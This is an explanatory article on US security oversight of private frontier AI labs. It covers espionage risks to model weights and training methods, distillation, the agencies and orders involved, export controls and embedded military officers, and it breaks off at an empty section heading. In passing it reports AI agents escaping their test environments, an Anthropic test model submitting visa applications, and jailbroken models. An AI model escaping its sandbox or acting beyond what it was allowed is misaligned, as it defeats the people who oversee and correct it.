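# Military and security oversight of private AI labs, and the debate over foreign-national researchers

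## What a frontier AI lab holds and which agencies watch over it

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. They are private businesses that recruit worldwide, and many of their researchers are not US citizens. Their models also have military uses. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

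Security oversight means government efforts to learn about or control how a frontier AI lab guards its technology and who can access it. In the United States, it has led to two disputes in particular, over whether military officers should work inside the labs and whether a researcher's nationality should decide what they may see. The government's stated reason for concern is espionage. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The agency said of AI labs that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people".

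### What a spy would want

The most obvious target is the model itself. During training, a computer adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, defines them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the weights) and suitable computers can run the model. A thief can therefore use it without doing the research himself, and can train it further for his own purposes. The company that built it can neither see what he does nor cut him off.

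Model weights are files, so they leak when somebody copies them. This makes them easier to guard than most secrets, because a company can keep the copies on a few servers, limit who logs in and watch for large outbound transfers.

Training methods are harder. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, define them as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways of cleaning training data, ways of improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. Much of the field's progress comes from such things. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power necessary for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over one year that compounds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and over two years to a factor of 8. On that average, a developer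 whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times the computing power to get the same result. (The figure measures the progress of the whole field, so one stolen technique would bring only part of it.)

The same method exists in code on laptops, internal documents, chat messages, and the heads of the people who use it. Some methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND study gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot rely on securing a few large items. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation,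 which means letting each person see only part of the information.

They also list 44 ways methods can get out, and the experts rated the human ones, such as recruiting an employee or getting one to talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. That finding comes from the yes-or-no judgements of twenty specialists, not from a count of actual thefts. Still, it explains why debates about AI security turn so quickly to staff.

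A thief also gains something different from stealing weights than from stealing a method. Stolen weights give the thief one working model that can be used at once. A stolen method is useful only to someone with computers, data and good engineers, but it improves every model they train afterwards. The RAND study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making models usable.

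Unreleased models are a third kind of secret. Labs usually have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and for some time only employees and chosen partners can use them. A spy can learn from such a model without stealing its weights, because anyone with access, whether authorized or stolen, can question it and keep the answers. Done on a large scale, this becomes distillation, which Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes as one AI system repeatedly querying another to mimic its performance. Distillation produces an imitation of the model, not a copy of its weights. It also works on released models through customer accounts, so restricting which rooms employees may enter does not stop it.

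Finally, labs test their models for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results are short and readable, and a foreign intelligence service can learn from them how far the lab has got. A detailed result may also describe the attack itself, such as a way to exploit an unpatched flaw in widely used software. A person can memorize this information or take it out of the building on a sheet of paper, and the recipient can use it without the model or the computers needed to run it.

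### Classified contracts and unclassified research

Most of this material is commercially secret but not classified. Under American law, classified information is generally information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. A company that takes on classified work must get government approval for its premises and follow government rules for storage and access. The employees who do the work need personal security clearances, which the government grants only to US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. A company that does no classified work has none of these duties and sets its own rules for protecting its research, as any firm does with its trade secrets.

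In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's relationship with these four companies as intimate, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on classified military networks (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

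But a model that runs on a classified network need not have been developed as classified work. The company trains it in ordinary offices and data centres, with private money, mainly to sell it to the public, and the military gets a version of the finished product. The government owned the laboratories and secrets behind nuclear weapons from the start, but it came to AI late and as a customer. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, judged that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government is "playing catch-up". So clearance rules cover the employees who handle the government's secrets, but not the much larger group who develop the models.

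That arrangement may not hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection for training methods. The lower two are close to what careful companies already do. The top two involve isolated facilities, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and vetting to government standards. The RAND team thinks companies might need the government's help with some of these measures.

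Oversight may already be expanding in cryptography. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work in the field and asking to see significant code-breaking results first (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, The Straits Times, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA replied that it was not slowing down technology, but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Since clearances go almost only to citizens, requiring them would keep most foreign researchers out of the field even if the rule did not mention nationality.

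### The agencies and their powers

Several American agencies share responsibility for security at frontier labs, but none is in charge overall. Most of them can ask the labs to take security measures but cannot require them to.

The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has power over AI labs mostly as a large customer, so it has much less power over a lab that sells it nothing. It can write security terms into a contract, end the contract, or designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which shuts the supplier's products out of defence work. It gave Anthropic that designation in a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models, which came to include the company's foreign workforce. In June 2026 President Trump increased the Pentagon's power over suppliers with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*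 (2026), which directs the national security agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially alter it without their approval. The agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, and any exception may last a year at most.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gives its director a separate role, deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but they are free to refuse. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models,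 top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. Of these, only running a copy on government computers would give the government the model's weights.

The NSA founded its AI Security Center in 2023, after an internal study identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, SecurityWeek reported. The center's stated purpose, on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, is to secure AI in national security systems and among defence suppliers. NSPM-11 extended its work to "willing private-sector companies" at the frontier, whether or not they hold defence contracts. The center's support includes threat intelligence, joint exercises that attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses, better protection of data centres,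 and help vetting personnel by examining each person's record, contacts and finances.

The FBI investigates espionage and the theft of trade secrets inside the United States. Unlike the NSA, it can seek warrants, question employees and arrest suspects. It also warns companies about threats. In September 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, in an advisory on Chinese companies that distil American models.

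The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no authority over private firms. Under NSPM-11, the director's main task is to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The director also shares responsibility for the partnerships with willing companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology. It can require a licence before controlled technology leaves the country, or before a foreign person inside the country receives it, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country (a "deemed export"). It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated kind of transfer. BIS can use these powers without a contract. The section of Executive Order 14409 on frontier models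 does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but it leaves existing export law unchanged. In the same month as the order, the administration barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

The Commerce Department also has a testing centre, CAISI, at its standards institute, NIST. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. It also evaluates Chinese models. It does not inspect how companies guard their models.

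The centre's long title comes from a presidential order of September 2026 that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The renaming did not change the tasks described here, and the old names are still in use.

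### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

A foreign national is anyone who is not a citizen of the country in question, whether or not they have the right to live there. The US export law term "foreign person" is narrower when applied to individuals, because it excludes lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected people such as refugees.

Suppose two Indian citizens work as engineers at the same lab in San Francisco, one with a green card and the other on a temporary work visa. Both are foreign nationals, but only the one on the visa is a foreign person. If BIS requires a licence to release controlled source code to Indian foreign persons, the lab needs one to show the code to the visa holder but not to the green card holder. If the government instead bars all foreign nationals, both engineers lose access. A colleague who was born in India but is now a naturalised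 American is neither a foreign national nor a foreign person, because both terms depend on current legal status rather than place of birth.

### Main events of 2026

- February: The Trump administration designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- April: Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release.
- April: The White House accuses China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models.
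- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models.
- 5 June: Trump signs NSPM-11, on AI in the national security agencies.
- June: The administration bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models; it later lifts the restrictions.
- August: The NSA's deputy director says the agency wants access to all models.
- 8 September: The NSA, the FBI and CISA publish their advisory on distillation by Chinese companies.
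- 22 September: Trump orders the change from "artificial" to "super" intelligence, as Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reports.
- Early December: A scandal over a suspected Chinese spy engulfs the chipmaker Nvidia.
- 6 December: Reuters reports that the NSA is considering clearances for AI work on cryptography.
- 8 December: The NSA says it is working with the labs against foreign spies.

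## How the US government oversees the security of private AI labs

Security oversight focuses on AI security. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, defines this as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". This means that outsiders cannot read the secrets, nobody can tamper with the system, and it works when its users need it.

Product-safety regulation instead aims to keep a company's products from harming people. Securing a chatbot's weights doesn't make its dangerous medical advice safe, and a harmless translation model still passes if a spy has copied it. A buyer's conditions are set by contract and may cover security, but they bind only a company that wants the sale, and most lapse when the contract ends. Under state ownership, the government has no outside company to persuade because it owns the laboratory, as it does the nuclear weapons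 laboratory at Los Alamos. No American frontier lab is state-owned.

In practice the first two overlap. When officials test an unreleased model for hacking skill, the result helps them judge whether the company should sell it and how much harm its theft would do. Most of the oversight the government set up in 2026 combines the two, and officials learn much more from it about what models can do than about a lab's locks, logs and staff.

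### Degrees of power

The weakest form of government oversight is asking a company to report events such as break-ins. Testing is stronger because officials examine the model themselves instead of relying on the company's account. Standing access goes further by letting officials look at any time, while a test covers one model for an agreed period. A say over who may work on a model is stronger still, and the greatest power is to stop a company from releasing or selling a model.

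The table lists the main instruments roughly from weakest to strongest. A strong instrument can still be narrow in scope, as with the Pentagon's power over its own suppliers.

| Instrument | Companies covered | What the government gains | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, a one-page pledge (September 2026) | Six signatories | Promises of internal controls and audits | No |
| Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | AI developers | Being told | Not by law |
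| CAISI testing agreements | Five developers | Testing | Only by consent |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Developers of the most capable closed models | Testing for up to 30 days; reportedly, limits on staff access meanwhile | No |
| NSPM-11 partnerships | "Willing" companies | Joint security work, help with vetting | No |
| Industrial-security rules | Firms with classified contracts | Inspection, a say over staff and owners | Yes |
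| NSPM-11 supplier policy | Suppliers to national security agencies | Power to end contracts | Through contracts |
| Export controls | Any company with controlled technology | Power to stop transfers | Yes |

### Promises and incident reports

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended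 the meeting but declined to sign.

The Accord does very little to help the government oversee security. At one page, it is too short to include the details an auditor needs, such as which systems to inspect or what counts as a failure. It mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'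 led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan found that the Force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff. But its members keep the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Michael is to build a system through which labs report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The leaders warned companies that they would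 not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so the early reporting concerns misbehaving models at least as much as spies.

A reporting duty depends on a clear definition of what to report and a penalty for failing to report it. The Force cannot impose either by itself, and it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

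### Testing before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that government evaluators can examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and that specialists from other agencies may take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

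Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Someone who steals a model's weights can usually train the safeguards away, so testing these versions comes closer to measuring what a thief would get. But the agreements depend on the developers' consent, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" without mentioning any power to delay a release.

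Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, could have been much stricter. Before the May draft, some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Both the draft and the final order ruled that out. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and some in industry wanted 14 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026), but Trump settled on 30.

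Agencies first develop a classified set of tasks to measure how good models are at hacking, and choose a threshold score. A developer can then ask whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the optional 30-day access period can follow, and the developer may work with officials to choose which partners receive the model next. The text in the Federal Register places conditions on this access covering confidentiality, intellectual property and "insider-risk". The insider-risk conditions are needed because each additional official with access could leak or steal the model.

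The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but considers the NSA benchmarks and the review window significant new mechanisms. The order has a precedent from 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers to test their systems before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

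The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they presented the resulting framework to a group of companies at the White House, and they do not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed sources and press reports. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials asked companies to submit models close to launch, not early versions, and officials from several agencies will share the review.

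The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Theft is hardly a concern once a company has published a model's weights, but the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most. Some American open-weight developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

The reported term that would most affect lab staff is a limit on their access to a model during the review period. The government would require the submitted model to be kept in a high-security environment with every access logged in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios, as quoted by Nolan. If the report is right, a lab that submits a model would accept limits on its own engineers' use of it for up to a month. Labs use their newest models for their own research, so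 the limits would hinder that work. They would also reduce the number of people able to copy or query the model just before release. The quoted passage doesn't specify which employees would be affected, and nothing in the report suggests that the limit would depend on nationality.

### Inspections and foreign owners

President George H. W. Bush founded the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993. Its rules apply to every company that needs classified information for its work. To join, a company must be sponsored by a government agency, or by a contractor already in the program, because of a specific need. The company must then obtain a facility clearance, which is a government finding that it is fit to handle classified information.

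At a company with a facility clearance, the top managers and the security officer need personal clearances. The company must run a programme against insider threats and report security breaches, suspicious approaches to employees and changes of ownership. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most such companies and can suspend or withdraw the facility clearance, which shuts the company out of classified work. This arrangement is the closest that current American practice comes to standing access. Stationing military officers inside a company would go further, because they would see the work as it happened.

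A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. The more power the foreign interest has, the stricter the remedy. For a small shareholder with no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding them from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign investor has a board seat, the company usually needs a formal agreement and a security committee of cleared Americans. A foreign majority owner may have to give its voting rights to government-approved American proxies.

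A cleared company can still employ foreign nationals, but it must keep them away from classified material, which it can do by putting that work in a separate building or subsidiary. Because labs develop their models as unclassified work, the inspectors may never see the offices where a lab creates its most valuable secrets.

### Help for willing companies, conditions for suppliers

One clause of NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to do so. The clause does not require companies to take part.

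The White House text lists threat intelligence, joint testing, security research that companies "cannot undertake alone", and the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive. The help with vetting would give the government a say in whom a lab trusts, although the company would still make the decision. The NSA's work with labs against foreign spies, which it confirmed in December, is of this kind. Labs have reason to accept such help because they can watch their own networks but cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's discussions about which employee to approach.

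Under NSPM-11, AI suppliers must meet the government's conditions or risk losing its contracts. Lawyers at Crowell write in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that they expect agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract terms. Agencies must end contracts with repeat offenders, including subcontracts. The policies go well beyond security. For example, they cover the reliability of AI systems and forbid building "ideological bias" into them. A lab could therefore lose its government business over something unrelated to theft or spying, though it could still sell to everyone else.

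### How voluntary is it?

The scheme in Executive Order 14409 is nearly voluntary in the ordinary sense, meaning that a company that declines loses only what the scheme offered. The order contains no penalties, but Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner. The contracts may not count as something the scheme offered, since a lab might have won them without any review.

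In October, the day after the Force's first full meeting, Emil Michael vowed to use export controls, among other tools, on AI companies that "don't cooperate with the government", in the words of The Information's summary of its interview with him, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals using a technology, and added that the Justice Department could act too. As a precedent, he said that the government had found that an Anthropic model was jailbroken, that the company refused to pull it back, and that within two hours it was under export controls.

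Export controls can cut a lab off from its foreign customers and, through the deemed-export rule, from the work of its foreign staff. A lab with many researchers from abroad is therefore more exposed than one staffed by Americans. The lab would also have trouble contesting the decision, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review, though the lab could still argue that the government violated the Constitution.

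The scope of the threat is less clear. Michael's example was a refusal to withdraw a model that officials thought dangerous, and he said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". An emergency power of that kind is compatible with voluntary review before release, just as many products that need no licence can still be recalled. But "cooperate" could also mean submitting models for review, reporting incidents promptly or accepting help with vetting. Michael is responsible for both the government's relationship with the labs and the incident-reporting system. No public document sets out what he may demand, so a cautious lab will assume the broader meaning.

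Neither the executive order nor NSPM-11 mentions export controls, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out, yet within weeks, in June, the government used them against Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the order and treats the June directive as a direct expression of the government's control over the labs. That is a fair reading of the relationship but not of the order itself, because a lab can decline any of these arrangements without breaking the law. After what happened in June, however, it cannot be confident that declining will have no other consequences.

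### The charge of secrecy and improvisation

Critics of the August framework want different amounts of regulation but agree that the rules should not be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", as Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found the secrecy "baffling" and rejected the idea of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

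Their argument is partly about public confidence and partly about fairness. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat two companies alike without knowing the rules. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considers this secrecy especially dangerous under a president whom it accuses of retaliating against his enemies. Smaller labs also have a commercial worry, since only a handful of companies were involved.

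Critics accuse the government of improvising because of how it handled particular models. It took two Anthropic models off the market in June and then worked with the company on their security. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to another model later that month. Forlini thinks the framework is probably an attempt to formalise such dealings. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Rasser complains that the government lacks options between doing nothing and a shutdown.

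The administration's reply, pieced together from several statements, is that working with companies case by case is faster and less harmful than a licensing system. In the order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead. Trump praised the Accord's signatories for "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

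Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Finance has a model for this in FINRA, an industry body that polices stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. But FINRA has authority over brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it, and no such law exists for AI labs. In CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, writes that self-regulation can be effective, but only if the government and others take part.

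The government has good reason to classify the framework's hacking tests. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills officials fear most. This does not explain why the public may not know which agencies take part, how long they have to complete the review, what a company must do with its staff during it, or how the company can contest a decision. Forlini could not establish whether these details were kept secret for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason.

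### Proposals for binding duties

Several proposals would replace these arrangements with legal duties. An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and national security, called for democratic governments to "regulate robustly", with the European Union's AI Act as a partial model. Under that law, developers must document what their models can do and reduce the most serious risks. They must also protect the most capable models, and the hardware those models run on, against cyberattack. This security duty applies to American labs that sell such models in Europe. The article criticised the Act for delaying the powers to enforce these duties until August 2026.

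*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants the largest companies to publish safety and security plans, comply with them and submit to outside audits, with regulators able to enforce the rules. She co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian leadership. She told Nolan's readers that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

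The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. The institute adds that government testers might work faster than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs.

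CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, is hardly ready for that. In May it had a new director, Chris Fall. By November it was a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to an account relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to the same account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White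 House official cited coordination problems.

Testers close to the president might go easy on companies he favours or be hard on those he is fighting, though no public evidence shows that this has happened. The centre was never legally independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Closer supervision might even help when half a dozen agencies want access to the same model. The end of publication is more serious, because outside experts could once compare the centre's findings with their own and now have much less to check.

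## Military officers inside private AI projects

An embedded officer is a serving military officer who is stationed inside a private company and reports to the military chain of command. The press also uses "embedded" for other people, including company engineers who work at the Pentagon. Knowing whom a person reports to, what they may see, and what they may order helps to tell these cases apart.

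An officer counts as embedded in an AI lab only if he or she reports to the military. A retired general on a lab's payroll does not qualify, because he answers to the lab. How much power the government gains depends on what the officer can see and stop, and the phrase "an officer embedded in an AI lab" could refer to very different arrangements. Suppose the Army posts a major to a lab in San Francisco. If she only attends security meetings and passes on warnings, she is a liaison. If she can also read access logs and researchers' messages, she is a permanent inspector. If she can suspend an engineer's access or stop a training run, the Army shares control of the company.

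### Five arrangements that people confuse

Of the arrangements in the table, only the first two involve embedded officers.

| Arrangement | Reports to | May see | May order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant representatives at defence contractors | The Pentagon | Work on Pentagon contracts | Correction or rejection of faulty goods |
| Army security officers in the Manhattan Project | The project's commanding general | Personal records, letters, phone calls | Limits on access and travel |
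| Executives in the Army's Detachment 201 | The Army, while on duty | What the Army shows them | Nothing at their companies as officers |
| OpenAI engineers at the Pentagon | OpenAI | Some military use of OpenAI's models | Nothing in the military |
| Former officers and spies hired by labs | The lab | What the lab allows | What the job allows |

In peacetime, military officers inside private companies usually serve as plant representatives. American military services long kept offices inside the factories that built their aircraft and missiles, and in 1990 the Pentagon merged most of these offices into what is now the Defense Contract Management Agency. Most of the agency's staff are civilians, but serving officers often command its offices at large plants. Staff there check that the goods match the contract, track costs and delivery dates, and accept or reject the finished product. At aircraft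 factories, a military officer must also approve the contractor's test flights of government planes.

These powers extend only as far as the contracts that grant them. A plant representative at an aircraft maker has no say over the airliners on the next production line, and only a contracting officer can change what the company has agreed to deliver. A representative at an AI lab would have much less to inspect, because the lab sells the military access to a model it developed for general use, and the government relies mainly on sellers' own quality checks when it buys commercial products. The representative could check the military version of the model but would have no authority in the research offices where most of the lab's secrets are.

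Detachment 201 works in the opposite direction, bringing company executives into the Army. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced four part-time senior advisers, all lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Task & Purpose, a military news site, called the rank unusually high for people commissioned directly from civilian life. It also traced the unit's name to the code a web server returns when it has created something new.

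Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually* (2025) pointed out that the Army had not said which projects the tech executives in the corps would work on. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the group with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and plans for autonomous systems and defence against drones. None of this work involves overseeing AI companies. Three more executives joined in June 2026, none from a frontier lab.

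The time commitment is also small. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, gives a minimum of 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, some of which members can work from home. Bosworth is the awkward case because he is both an Army officer and the chief technology officer of Meta, which builds frontier models. But his military duty is to advise generals, and the Army's description includes no duty to report on Meta. The usual criticism of the unit is that companies may gain influence over the military, since members advise an institution that buys from their employers.

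OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon report to the company, though they too are easy to mistake for embedded officers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal under which company engineers with security clearances help the government use its models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A contract amendment that Biddle obtained allows the engineers to work as far forward as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* accurately describes them as engineers "embedded within the Pentagon", but this section concerns military officers embedded in private AI projects. The engineers see some of what the military does but cannot give soldiers orders. OpenAI's leverage comes from its control of the safeguards and the cloud service, and from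 its right to end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

Finally, labs hire people who have left government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired intelligence veterans for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. In November 2026 OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he stepped down as Army Secretary, the Army's civilian head (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). In June he had sworn technology executives into Detachment 201. Former officials bring contacts and ways of thinking from their old jobs, but they answer to the company and have no right to see new classified intelligence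 unless the government grants them access for a current purpose.

### How the Army guarded the Manhattan Project

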